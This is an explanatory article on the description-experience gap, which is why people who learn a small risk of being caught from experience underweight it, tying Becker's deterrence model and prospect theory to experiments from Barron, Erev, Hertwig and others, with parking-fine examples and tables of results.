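# Why people underweight a rare risk of being caught when they learn it from experience

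## Two ways of learning the risk of being caught

People who read that an outcome has a small probability tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about the same outcome by acting and watching what happens tend to choose as if it were less likely. This difference is called the description-experience gap. Psychologists first found it in choices between small money gambles, but it is also relevant to law enforcement, where the chance of punishment is often small and few people see a figure for it.

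Take a person who can comply with a rule or break it. Complying pays 0. Breaking the rule pays 1 if nobody notices and costs 10 if the authorities catch the violation. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the authorities notice and punish any single violation, is 0.1. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so the expected value of violating is

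0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

Violating is therefore a slightly bad bet. Nine times in ten, the violator ends up better off than someone who complied, but the loss on the tenth is slightly larger than the gains from the other nine combined.

### Probability times penalty

The standard economic treatment of this choice is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which applied the ordinary economic theory of choice to lawbreaking. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it (more value, as they judge it) than from spending their time and resources some other way. That expected utility depends partly on the probability of conviction *p* and the size of the punishment *f*. The product *p* × *f* is the expected penalty, and the expected income from the offence is the gain minus the expected penalty. Becker's offender keeps the gain even when punished, so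 a net loss of 10 corresponds to a gain of 1 and a penalty of 11. The expected income is then 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.1, as before.

A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value and is indifferent to how widely the outcomes spread around it. For such a person the expected penalty is all that matters, and an enforcer can trade one of its two parts against the other:

| Detection probability | Penalty | Expected penalty | Expected value of violating |
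|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Catching more offenders costs more than raising fines because it takes police, judges and juries. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, since somebody else receives what the offender loses. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of catching them towards zero and raise the penalty to match. Jolls (2004), in *On Law Enforcement with Boundedly Rational Actors*, quotes a textbook illustration by the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. Double parking does $10 of harm. A city that catches every offender should fine each one $10, but a city that hires one part-time inspector and catches one offender in a thousand can get the same deterrence with a fine of $10,000.

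Becker did not believe that real offenders were risk neutral. People with judicial experience commonly held that a change in the probability of conviction deters more than a change in the punishment, and early estimates for seven felonies in the United States supported this view. In Becker's model, this pattern means that offenders, on balance, like risk. Cutting the probability while raising the penalty makes offending a riskier gamble, so people who like risk will offend more. He also allowed that juries might be reluctant to convict when punishments are very high. Still, he assumed that offenders treat a probability of 0.1 as 0.1. It is equally possible that they have ordinary attitudes to risk but give the probability the wrong weight.

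### Decision weights

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built that possibility into their 1979 prospect theory. In expected-value theory, a person multiplies each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, the person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which measures how much the outcome influences the choice. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices, without asking how likely they think each outcome is. Small probabilities get weights above the actual probability, and large probabilities get weights below it. The theory can therefore explain why the same person buys a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, because in both cases a remote outcome counts for more than its odds justify.

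Let *w* be the weight on being caught in the example, and let 1 − *w* be the weight on getting away with it. (Prospect theory does not require the two weights to add up to one, but the simplification does no harm here.) Violating looks attractive when

(1 − *w*) × 1 − *w* × 10 > 0,

that is, when *w* is below 1/11, or about 0.091. The true probability of 0.1 lies just above that line, so a modest error in either direction settles the matter. With a weight of 0.15 the violation seems to be worth −0.65 and the person complies. With a weight of 0.05 it seems to be worth +0.45 and the person breaks the rule.

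Prospect theory holds that people overweight small probabilities. A small chance of punishment should therefore deter more than its expected value suggests when people are told the probability, and an enforcer with a small budget should want to publish it. But the theory also holds that each additional unit of loss hurts less as the loss grows, which is called diminishing sensitivity. Jolls points out that raising a parking fine from $8,000 to $10,000 should therefore matter far less than raising it from nothing to $2,000, so a very large fine deters less than its size suggests. Some of the evidence for overweighting is also ambiguous, because it shows only that people exaggerate the difference between a small chance and no chance at all. This could mean that they overweight small chances, but Jolls notes that they may instead weigh small chances accurately and misjudge zero.

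### Learning the odds by reading and by acting

The participants in these experiments had read the odds, a further limit to the evidence that hardly anyone remarked on for a long time. A typical participant chose once between a sure $3 and a gamble described in words such as "$4 with probability .8", and rarely found out what happened. One review of choices between a sure amount and a gamble of equal expected value covered 226 choice situations, and in all of them the participants worked from a written summary.

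Hertwig, Barron and colleagues named the two situations in a 2004 paper, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, which reported an experiment comparing them. In a decision from description, a person reads the possible outcomes and their probabilities before choosing. In a decision from experience, the person observes outcomes before choosing and is not given the probabilities. They defined a rare event as one with a probability of 0.2 or less, which includes detection at 0.1, though they admitted the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary.

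One standard problem in this research closely resembles a decision about whether to comply with a rule. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe a choice between losing 3 for sure and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss could be paying for parking, and the gamble could be parking without paying. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most people choose the sure loss when they read the odds, but most take the gamble when they learn about the two options by trying them.

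"Trying them" can mean several things, and the differences matter when comparing experiments with real enforcement. In the usual lab experiment, a participant sees two unmarked buttons on a screen, and each press draws a random outcome from that button's distribution.

In the sampling paradigm, participants first try both buttons for as long as they like, with nothing at stake, and then make one choice that counts. In the running example, a person could try a series of imaginary violations, see +1, +1, −10, +1, and only then decide whether to break the rule. Few offenders can practice this way, although watching what happens to other people comes close.

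In the feedback paradigm, the participant earns or loses money with every press and learns along the way. With partial feedback, participants see only the outcome of the button they pressed. With full feedback, they also see what the other button would have paid. A taxpayer who declares everything has partial feedback, because nobody tells them whether a false return would have gone undetected. A passenger who buys a train ticket and sees that no inspector came through the carriage has something closer to full feedback.

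Partial feedback can also produce the opposite of the general pattern. Someone who is caught on an early attempt may stop breaking the rule altogether and so never discover how rare punishment is. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Hertwig and Wulff treat it as a case in which experience makes people act as if a rare event were more likely than it is. Experience can therefore deter some individuals, even though a group as a whole usually underweights the risk.

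### Underweighting is not underestimation

Some people who break rules under a small risk of punishment think the risk is even smaller than it is. Jolls describes a study of drivers who drank alcohol at least occasionally. They rated their own chance of arrest when driving over the legal limit as lower than the average driver's, whether they said they sometimes drove in that state or never did. That is underestimation, an error in what a person believes or reports. The drivers compared themselves with other drivers and not with the true arrest rate, so the study does not show how far their estimates were from the truth. Not everyone underestimates the risk, and Jolls cites evidence that young men with a history of offending put their chance of arrest above the rate in official statistics.

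People can underweight a rare event in their choices even while they overestimate its probability. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009), 24 students chose a hundred times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, with full feedback. The two options had the same expected value. From round 51 onwards, the students also estimated after each choice how likely the 20-point loss was on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, although the rate they had seen was about 16%. A 27% chance of losing 20 points is an expected loss of 5.4, which is worse than losing 3, but the students took the risky option 80% of the time in those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 showed both tendencies, so the result does not come from averaging students who only overestimated the risk with others who only underweighted it.

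The students' beliefs still had some effect, since those who gave higher estimates tended to avoid the risky button more. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) found the same combination of high estimates and risky choices in three further experiments. They traced it to a mistaken belief, common but not universal among participants, that outcomes followed a pattern they could exploit. Someone who expects losses fairly often but thinks they can predict them has good reason to take the risky option on most rounds and switch to the safe one when a loss seems due. On this account, the participants' choices were consistent with their mistaken belief. That weakens the idea that a faulty mental process gives rare events too little weight. The choices still count as underweighting, because the term only describes choosing *as if*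 an event were less likely than it is.

The wider literature also supports separating people's estimates of a risk from the weight they give it when choosing. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviewed studies that asked people in the sampling paradigm how often a rare event had occurred, and found that their answers were about right or slightly too high. Publishing the true detection rate may therefore correct a driver who underestimates the risk of being caught, but Barron and Yechiam's students would have learned that the risk was lower than they thought.

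Jolls also shows that a low perceived risk does not, by itself, undermine Becker's case for rare and heavy penalties. If people believe the detection probability is half its true value, the enforcer can double the fine to restore the lost deterrence, and raising fines is still cheaper than hiring inspectors. The same applies to decision weights. If the weight on being caught is always half the true probability, every row of the table above loses the same share of its deterrent effect, and no row becomes better than another. Becker's even trade fails if that share grows as detection gets rarer. If the weight drops to zero below some threshold, no fine can make up for it, because the fine is multiplied by zero.

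### Why detection fits the pattern

Whether the weight can fall that far depends on what information people have, and they have little about detection. The penalty is often public, and sometimes printed on a sign at the scene, but the probability of detection is rarely public. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the criminologist Gary Kleck and his co-authors interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States by telephone and compared their perceived risks of punishment with official data. Their survey is the main basis for the claim that perceived and actual risks of punishment are almost unrelated, which Kleck (2016) defends in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*. Criminologists disagree about what this implies, and *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes one camp that sees the mismatch as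 a challenge to the idea of deterrence and another that considers it misleading and uninformative. Either way, people who do not know the official rate cannot be making a decision from description, at least where the probability is concerned.

They have their own record, which consists mostly of violations that went undetected. In the running example, a person who has broken the rule ten times has a 35% chance of never having been caught. Such a person gained 1 from each violation and has no experience that counts against the next. Even a violator caught once in twelve attempts is ahead by a total of 1.

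Becker's trade makes the record even less informative. All three policies in the table have the same expected penalty, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would not care which one was in force. After ten violations under the first policy, with detection at 0.5, about 0.1% of people have a clean record. With detection at 0.01, about 90% do. Polinsky's double parker, who faces one chance in a thousand, would have to offend 693 times to have an even chance of getting at least one ticket. Hertwig and Wulff make the same calculation for a vaccine side effect that affects two children in 10,000. A doctor would need to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing it.

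A cheap enforcement policy of this kind relies entirely on a fine that most violators will not receive for years, if ever. Raising the fine from 110 to 1,100 would not change the experience of the nine in ten violators whose first ten violations went unnoticed.

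## 1998 to 2004: the first experiments on choices from experience

An unsafe shortcut at work usually saves a little time and rarely causes an injury. A worker who takes it every day without harm is reassured in the same way as a driver who parks illegally and never gets a ticket. In *Accidents and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1998), Barkan, Zohar and Erev treated accidents as a problem of risky choice and compared four models of it. Hertwig and colleagues list this paper among four early studies in which people chose as if rare events were less likely than they really were. The results were surprising because much evidence supported prospect theory, which predicts the opposite.

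### Four hundred choices with no odds to read

Another of the four was Barron and Erev's *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions* (2003). Their participants made 400 choices between two unmarked buttons in the feedback paradigm, with partial feedback.

In one problem, the first button paid 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while the second always paid 3. The gamble was worth 3.2 on average, slightly more than the sure 3. Barron and Erev's participants chose it 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two options in words for their 1979 paper, only 20% of people took the gamble.

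The rare event in this problem is getting nothing. If a person multiplies each amount by its decision weight, the two options are equally attractive when the weight on getting nothing is 0.25, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. The true probability is 0.2. Most participants who read the problem in Kahneman and Tversky's study chose as if the weight were above 0.25, while most choices in the feedback experiment fit a weight below 0.25.

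A second problem kept the prizes and divided both chances of winning by four, so that participants chose between 3 with probability 0.25 and 4 with probability 0.2. Under expected utility theory, this change should not affect anyone's preference. But people who read the odds prefer the sure 3 in the first problem and lose their preference for the 3 in the second. This is called the certainty effect, and it is one of the standard objections to expected utility theory. Barron and Erev's participants moved the other way, choosing the safer option 37% of the time when it was certain and 49% when it was not. *Perceptual accuracy and conflicting effects of certainty on risk-taking behaviour* describes the same reversal in people who choose from experience, and adds that rats, which can only learn from experience, had shown the ordinary certainty effect.

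The results also held for rarer and larger outcomes. Participants chose a sure gain of 3 over a 10% chance of winning 32 in 72% of their choices, although the gamble was worth 3.2 on average. When the amounts were losses, they chose a 10% risk of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 in 60% of their choices, although the gamble lost 3.2 on average. In both cases they acted as if the 32 would hardly ever come up.

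Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, argued that a simple rule could account for the majority choice in eight of Barron and Erev's problems. The rule is to pick the option that is more likely to pay more on any one occasion. The gamble on 4 beats the sure 3 eight times in ten, so the rule predicts that people will choose the gamble. When the chance of getting 4 is 0.2 and the chance of getting 3 is 0.25, each option beats the other with probability 0.2, so the rule gives no preference, and participants split 51% to 49%.

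Someone who followed this rule in the running example would always violate, because violating beats complying nine times in ten. The size of the fine would make no difference, since the rule depends only on which option does better, not by how much. But most of the majorities in Barron and Erev's data were only around 60%, so many choices went against the rule. Blavatskyy suggested that people made some of these choices to find out what the buttons paid. The rule also does not explain the difference between reading and experience. A person who reads the odds could apply it too, yet 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's readers chose the sure 3.

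A further problem with comparing Barron and Erev's participants with Kahneman and Tversky's is that the first group learned from outcomes and chose 400 times, while the second read a description and chose only once. Repetition alone can be a good reason to take a gamble. Over 400 rounds, a sure 3 adds up to 1,200, while the gamble on 4 has an expected total of 1,280 and finishes ahead more than 99% of the time. Someone who knew the odds could sensibly refuse a single gamble but accept a series of 400, without giving any outcome the wrong weight.

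This argument does not work for the losses. A person who takes the 10% risk of losing 32 on every round loses 1,280 on average, against 1,200 for the sure loss, so repetition gives someone who knows the odds no reason to gamble. Still, making many choices in a row, with money at stake each time, may have led people to neglect rare events.

### One choice after free sampling

Hertwig and colleagues designed their 2004 experiment to separate experience from repetition. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and used six problems from Barron and Erev. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half used the sampling paradigm, in which they tried the buttons freely and then made one choice that counted in each problem. Each student received $4.50 for showing up and 2 cents for each point won.

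If people underweight rare events only when they make repeated choices with real consequences, the second group should not have underweighted them. The table shows the percentage of students who chose the option with the higher expected value. If an option is listed with a probability, its other possible outcome is 0.

| Problem | Higher expected value | Lower expected value | Chose higher, from description | Chose higher, from experience |
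|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 at 0.8 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 4 at 0.2 | 3 at 0.25 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | −3 for sure | −32 at 0.1 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | −3 for sure | −4 at 0.8 | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 32 at 0.1 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 32 at 0.025 | 3 at 0.25 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction that underweighting from experience would produce. Experience helped the students find the option with the higher expected value in Problems 1 and 4, where ignoring the rare event leads to that option, and hurt them in the other four. The first two problems also show the certainty effect among readers and its reversal among samplers. When the alternative stopped being certain, the share choosing the 4 rose from 36% to 64% among readers and fell from 88% to 44% among samplers.

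The students who sampled made only one choice that counted in each problem, so the underweighting does not require repeated choices that count. Their choices had a correlation of 0.93 with those of Barron and Erev's participants across the six problems. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that direct experience of the outcomes accounts for the underweighting.

Such a high correlation means the two experiments ranked the problems in much the same way, but the percentages differed. In Problem 3, 72% of the samplers took the risk of losing 32, compared with 60% of choices in the feedback experiment. In Problem 1, 88% of the samplers took the gamble on 4, compared with 63% of choices with feedback. Free sampling may produce a stronger effect than paid repetition, but the feedback figures are averages over all 400 rounds and include early presses by people who were still learning what the buttons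 did.

The design matters for enforcement because it extends the finding to people who have not yet broken a rule. Barron and Erev's participants resemble a habitual violator who learns the risk by repeatedly taking it. The Technion participants who sampled outcomes without gaining or losing anything are closer to someone who has watched many other drivers park without paying and is now deciding whether to try it. Most of them still chose as if the rare loss mattered little.

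### The exception, and a second group of students

Problem 2 was the exception, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. The share choosing the 4 was 20 percentage points lower among samplers than among readers, but only 25 students in each group answered any given problem. The gap was therefore between 16 readers and 11 samplers, which chance alone could produce. The problem was also a weak test because it compares a chance of 0.2 with a chance of 0.25, and anyone who underweights the first will probably underweight the second too, so the choice changes little. In Problem 6 the chances are 0.025 and 0.25, far enough apart for underweighting to affect the choice, and the difference between the groups was 52 points.

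A replication with more participants supports the view that Problem 2 was not a real exception. In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (2008), Hau, Pleskac and colleagues gave the same six problems to 44 psychology students in Basel, who sampled freely, and to 110 students who read descriptions online. They chose Basel partly because its psychology students probably had less training in quantitative reasoning than the engineering and economics students at the Technion. The average difference was smaller, at 27 points, but all six differences again went in the expected direction. This time the difference was significant for Problem 2 but not for Problem 4. The Basel groups were less closely matched than the Technion ones, since the readers worked online and only one of them, drawn at random, was paid for their choices. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people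 in later experiments on repeated choice have consistently acted as if they underweight rare events.

### Problem 3 as a parking fine

Problem 3 is the parking decision described earlier. Paying costs 3, the fine for not paying is 32, and an inspector catches one unpaid car in ten, so the expected penalty is 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the equivalent of not paying, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by sampling.

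The two options were almost equal in expected value. Choosing the worse one cost a student 0.2 points on average, which is less than half a cent, and the expected values in the other five problems also differed by 0.2 points or less. If a person multiplies the fine by its decision weight, the options are equal when that weight is 3/32, or about 0.094, just under the true probability of 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that experience can tip a nearly balanced decision. Problem 3 cannot show how much higher the fine would have to be before most samplers paid for parking.

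Taking the gamble also does not prove that a student gave the fine a weight below 0.1. Because of diminishing sensitivity, losing 32 may feel only eight times as bad as losing 3. If so, a student will pay for parking only when the weight on being caught is above 0.125, and one who weighs the risk accurately will take the gamble. The comparison between the groups is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. Readers and samplers faced the same amounts of money, so the way people feel about large losses does not explain why twice as many samplers took the risk.

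Problem 4 can be read as the same parking decision under a different policy. Paying still costs 3, but the fine is now 4 and the inspector catches eight in ten unpaid cars. The expected penalty is 3.2 under both policies, but the first imposes large fines rarely and the second imposes small fines often. In Problem 4, the rare event is not being caught. The next table shows the percentage of students in each group who chose the equivalent of not paying.

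| Group | Fine of 32, detection 0.1 | Fine of 4, detection 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Technion, from description | 36% | 72% |
| Technion, from experience | 72% | 44% |
| Basel, from description | 63% | 69% |
| Basel, from experience | 89% | 55% |

Becker's risk-neutral offender would be indifferent between the two policies, but the rare large fine deterred the Technion readers much better, as one would expect from prospect theory. The samplers there complied far more often under the frequent small fine. Samplers in Basel showed a similar result, while the Basel readers responded to the two policies in nearly the same way. An enforcer who relied only on the Technion readers would therefore pick the policy that worked worse for people who learned from outcomes.

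The comparison is suggestive at best. Neither research team set out to compare enforcement policies, and the students chose between gambles, with no rule to break and no inspector. Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002) had by then begun to study punishment directly. Still, the figures show that experience need not make people more willing to break rules. When detection is frequent, people neglect the rare chance of escaping it, which makes them more likely to comply.

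### Unseen or given too little weight

The Technion samplers made a median of 15 draws per problem, split about equally between the two buttons. With so few draws, most samplers saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied, and some never saw it. The choice percentages could therefore have come from two different processes.

A student who chose the gamble in Problem 3 might have tried it seven times, seen a loss of 0 each time, and concluded that it never led to a loss. Her choice was sensible given what she had seen, and she did not underweight any outcome. Another student might have drawn a loss of 32 once in ten tries, remembered it, and gambled anyway, giving the loss less weight than its frequency justified. Both count equally toward the 72% who gambled, but different things would change their minds. Someone could tell the first student about the possible loss, which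 the second already knows about.

*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out that the two groups differed in what information they had, as well as in how they learned. Everyone who read Problem 3 knew that a loss of 32 was possible, but a sampler who never drew that loss could not know it existed. Most real violators fall between the two groups in the 2004 experiment, since they often know the penalty but not the probability of detection.

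The term "underweighting" applies to both students because it describes only their choices. *Experience and rationality under risk* similarly notes that the early papers mainly reported differences in how often people chose each option and did not measure the weights. Economists later took more interest in the weights.

The distinction matters for the 2004 paper's most ambitious claim, that risky choice needs two theories, one for description and one for experience. In support, Hertwig and colleagues pointed to animals, which cannot read odds and so make all their decisions from experience. They cited a 1991 study by Leslie Real, who found that foraging bumblebees also underrate rare events and attributed this partly to the bees' limited memory. But if the students chose as they did only because the rare event was missing from their samples, one theory could be enough. Prospect theory might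 predict their choices if researchers applied it to the frequencies each student had seen.

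## 2006 to 2022: unlucky samples or too little weight

From 2006 onwards, psychologists and economists argued over how much of the description-experience gap arose because people saw too few rare events or none, and how much arose because they saw enough but still gave them too little weight. An enforcer could restore deterrence in the first case by telling people the true rate, but that might not be enough in the second.

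### Why most people see too few detections

If the authorities detect each violation independently with probability *p*, someone who commits *n* violations has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never getting caught. With a detection probability of 0.02 and 20 violations, this is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The table shows what 1,000 such people would typically experience.

| Times caught in 20 violations | People | Detection rate they observed |
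|---|---|---|
| 0 | 668 | 0% |
| 1 | 272 | 5% |
| 2 | 53 | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |

Together they commit 20,000 violations, and the authorities catch 400, or 2%. The average of the 1,000 personal rates is also 2%. But nobody has a personal rate of 2%, because 20 violations can only produce a multiple of 5%. The observed rate is 0% for 668 people and at least 5%, two and a half times the true rate, for the other 332.

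This lopsidedness is a property of the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of catches. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, use the standard formula for its skewness, (1 − 2*p*)/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is zero when the distribution is symmetrical. The skewness is 1.53 in the example and would still be 0.48 after 200 violations. It is smaller when detection is more common. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times and the rare event has a probability of 0.1, 392 of them will see it fewer than the expected two times, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often.

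The samples in the 2004 experiment were far more lopsided than that. Across the six problems, an average of 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues considered this consistent with binomial sampling, but in two problems the figure looks too high for chance alone. In Problems 1 and 4, the rare event was an outcome of 0 with probability 0.2, and 49 of 50 students saw it in less than 20% of their draws. By chance, this should happen to at most about two in three people who draw at least twice. The students decided when to stop drawing, which may have made their samples less representative.

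The samplers' choices depended heavily on what they had seen. In Problem 3, the one that resembles parking, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, 6 (46%) took it, compared with 36% of the students who read the odds. If 46% of all the samplers had gambled, the two groups would have differed by 10 percentage points instead of 36. But some of the 13 had seen the loss more often than expected, so their caution partly reflects bad luck.

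### The case for keeping prospect theory

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error explained almost the whole result. They noted that people can neglect a rare event because they see it too rarely, because they misjudge how often they saw it, or because they judge its frequency correctly but give it too little weight. Only the third would contradict prospect theory.

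They used Problem 6 as an example, a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 82 will see only zeros from the first button, and only 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 will see only zeros from the first and at least one 3 from the second, so they will think they are choosing between nothing and a possible 3. They take the 3, and the 2004 paper counts this as underweighting because the experimenters know the first button can pay 32.

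Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and used prospect theory to predict each choice, with the typical decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992. Most of the samplers' choices contradicted the predictions based on the true probabilities. When Fox and Hadar instead used the frequencies each student had seen, the theory correctly predicted most of the samplers' choices, about the same share as it did for the readers.

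They then repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, who also recalled the outcomes and estimated their probabilities. The median correlation between the frequencies a student had seen and the student's estimates was 0.97, so misjudgement played little part. Prospect theory's predictions were wrong for 60% of choices when based on the true probabilities, but right for 63% when based on the students' own estimates.

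The accuracy of the estimates is the more convincing half of this evidence. Guessing would match about half the choices, so 63% is a modest success. Almost any theory would also predict many of the matches, because a student who saw only zeros from one button had no rare event to overweight or underweight. Picking the button with the higher average so far is a much simpler rule that needs no decision weights, and it does well too. In the data that Wulff and colleagues pooled, the typical sampler followed this rule in 89% of choices when the sample had missed a possible outcome, and in 66% when it had not.

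### Experiments with accurate samples

If sampling error fully explains the gap, it should close once people see the rare event as often as its probability implies. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) tested this by having participants sample 40 times, with the outcomes arranged to match the true probabilities exactly. Hau and colleagues raised the payoffs tenfold in one experiment, which increased the typical number of draws from 11 to 33, and required 100 draws in another.

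Wulff and colleagues list eleven comparisons from studies of this kind. The gap is the difference between readers and samplers in percentage points.

| How researchers reduced or removed sampling error | Gap in each comparison |
|---|---|
| Higher payoffs, so that people draw more | 13.0 |
| A large fixed number of draws | 14.8, 14.8, 19.8 |
| Fixed draws that match the true probabilities exactly | 18.7, 22.7 |
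| A computer that steers the draws towards the true probabilities | 26.1, 4.1 |
| Readers get a written summary of what a sampler saw | 4.8, 10.0 |
| Only cases where the observed and true rates agree | 3.5 |

The weighted average is 14.8 points, so accurate samples do not generally eliminate the gap. But the results vary widely, and some of the methods introduce their own problems.

Written summaries can make the gap look too small. If a sampler has seen only zeros from one button and only 3s from the other, the reader given that summary has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3. Both people take the 3, so every such pair brings the measured gap closer to zero. Compulsory sampling can make the gap look too large, because a participant who has to press a button 100 times may stop paying attention or forget the early outcomes, and so misremember an accurate sample.

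Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, dealt with several of these problems. They first had 121 students in the Boston area choose between gambles with stated odds, to find how large a frequent prize had to be for each student to like it as much as a rare one. One pair was a 90% chance of the frequent prize and a 10% chance of $40. The students then chose between two gambles they valued almost equally. Some read the odds again, while the others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, and could keep a tally on paper. Those who drew knew that the experimenters would put the same balls back before the draw that counted, so anyone who kept count knew the exact odds.

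Among the readers, 56% chose the option with the rare prize, compared with 38% of the samplers. Sampling error cannot explain this difference, and neither can forgetting for the students who kept a full tally, as most did. The experiment is a limited guide to enforcement because the rare event was a prize rather than a penalty, and because the students were close to indifferent, so a small change in how they weighed the prize could have changed their choice.

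Barron and Ursino also returned to the 2003 experiment with 400 choices and kept only the participants who had seen the rare event about as often as expected. For the choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% risk of losing 32, this left 11 of the 24 participants. They took the risk 67% of the time, compared with 60% in the full group, which suggests that unrepresentative samples had not caused the risk-taking. In the matching problem with gains, accurate samples did make a difference, raising the share of choices for a 10% chance of 32 from 27% to 43%, still less than half. Eleven people are too few to settle either point.

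### High estimates and risky choices

Barron and Yechiam's students, who overestimated the chance of a rare loss and risked it anyway, had not seen unusually few losses either. Barron and Ursino describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Every student saw the same prepared sequence, in which the risky button lost 20 points in exactly 15 of 100 rounds.

The losses were unevenly spread, which makes the result harder to interpret. Ten came in the first 41 rounds and only five in the last 50. Over those last 50 rounds, the risky button lost an average of 2 points a round, while the safe button always lost 3. The students usually chose the risky button in those rounds, but going by recent outcomes was then a good strategy, so their choices alone are weak evidence that they gave the loss too little weight. Their estimates are even more puzzling, because they averaged 27% while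 the loss was occurring in 10% of rounds.

Barron and Yechiam found that after a loss, students were less willing to take the risk, even though they thought another loss was less likely. The lower estimates resemble the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random event is less likely to happen again right after it happens. They also fit Szollosi and colleagues' finding that many participants look for patterns in random outcomes.

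The result makes any survey that asks people how likely they are to get caught harder to interpret. Fox and Hadar's students accurately described what they had already seen, but Barron and Yechiam's students were inaccurate when they predicted the next round. People who answer a question such as "How likely is it that you would be caught if you did this tomorrow?" are making a prediction, so their answers may be too high even if they know the past rate well. A high answer also does not show that a person is deterred. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, drivers who have just been fined might drive more carefully while reporting a lower risk than they would have the week before.

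### People who stop after one bad outcome

A clean record can mislead people into continuing to violate, but an early penalty can also make them overestimate the risk of being caught and stop. Denrell and March (2001) analysed this second problem, the hot-stove effect. The overestimate can last indefinitely because people who have stopped learn nothing more about the risk, whereas an underestimate tends to be corrected as they keep violating.

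Suppose that each of the 1,000 people in the earlier example stops for good the first time they are caught. As before, 668 complete 20 violations without being caught. For the other 332, the average detection rate they have observed when they stop is about 20%. Someone caught on the first attempt has observed a rate of 100%, which would most likely have fallen to 5% if that person had committed the other 19 violations.

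Across all 1,000 people, the average observed rate is now 6.6%, more than three times the true rate. If people report what they have observed, a survey will show that they greatly overestimate the risk of detection on average. But two thirds of them have never been caught and have no reason from their own experience to stop, so the average alone is a poor measure of how many people the policy deters.

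Although early stopping works against the general tendency to take the risk when penalties are rare, it can produce the same choices as underweighting when gains are rare. For example, someone who tries a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32 and gets several zeros may give up before the first win. Barron and Ursino therefore treated the hot-stove effect as a possible cause of some of the 2003 results. Full feedback removes the problem, because a fare dodger who starts buying tickets after a fine can still notice how rarely inspectors come.

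### What the pooled data show

Many of these experiments had only a few dozen participants in each condition. Wulff and colleagues pooled the raw data from 80 sets of decisions from experience, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices. They compared these with 31,353 choices that 2,208 people made from description. All the data came from the sampling paradigm.

They measured the gap in two ways. Among samplers, choices that looked like underweighting were 9.7 percentage points more common than among readers, and choices that agreed with prospect theory, using its standard decision weights and the true probabilities, were 13.4 points less common. Both figures are well below the 36-point gap in the original experiment.

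The gap was much larger when one option had a certain outcome (20.2 points) than when both options were risky (about 7.5 points). In most of the examples about breaking rules, complying has a certain outcome, such as paying the parking fee, so the larger figure is more relevant. The smaller figure would apply to someone choosing between two doubtful tax deductions, either of which an auditor might reject.

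One reason for the difference is that two risky options can each contain a rare event, and if people neglect both, the effects may cancel out. Another is that many of these problems could not have revealed a gap, because people would have chosen the same option whether they overweighted or underweighted rare events. This was true of 40% of the choices between two risky options and 13% of the choices with a certain option.

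In problems with a certain option, the gap also grew as the rare event became less likely, which is a problem for a policy that relies on very rare detection. The gap shrank as people worked through more problems. Whether their pay depended on their choices made no detectable difference.

Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples, and the sampling error they produce, were the most important cause. People who could stop when they liked made a median of 14 draws when one option was certain and 22 when both were risky. In 36% of these cases, they missed at least one possible outcome.

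Sampling error still did not explain the whole gap. The researchers picked out 3,681 cases in which the observed rate was within a tenth of the true rate, so that 9% to 11% counted as a match for 10%. The gap remained in these cases, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. This comparison has a weakness, because people were not randomly assigned to accurate samples. Those who drew more outcomes were more likely to get an accurate sample, and they may also have chosen differently for other reasons.

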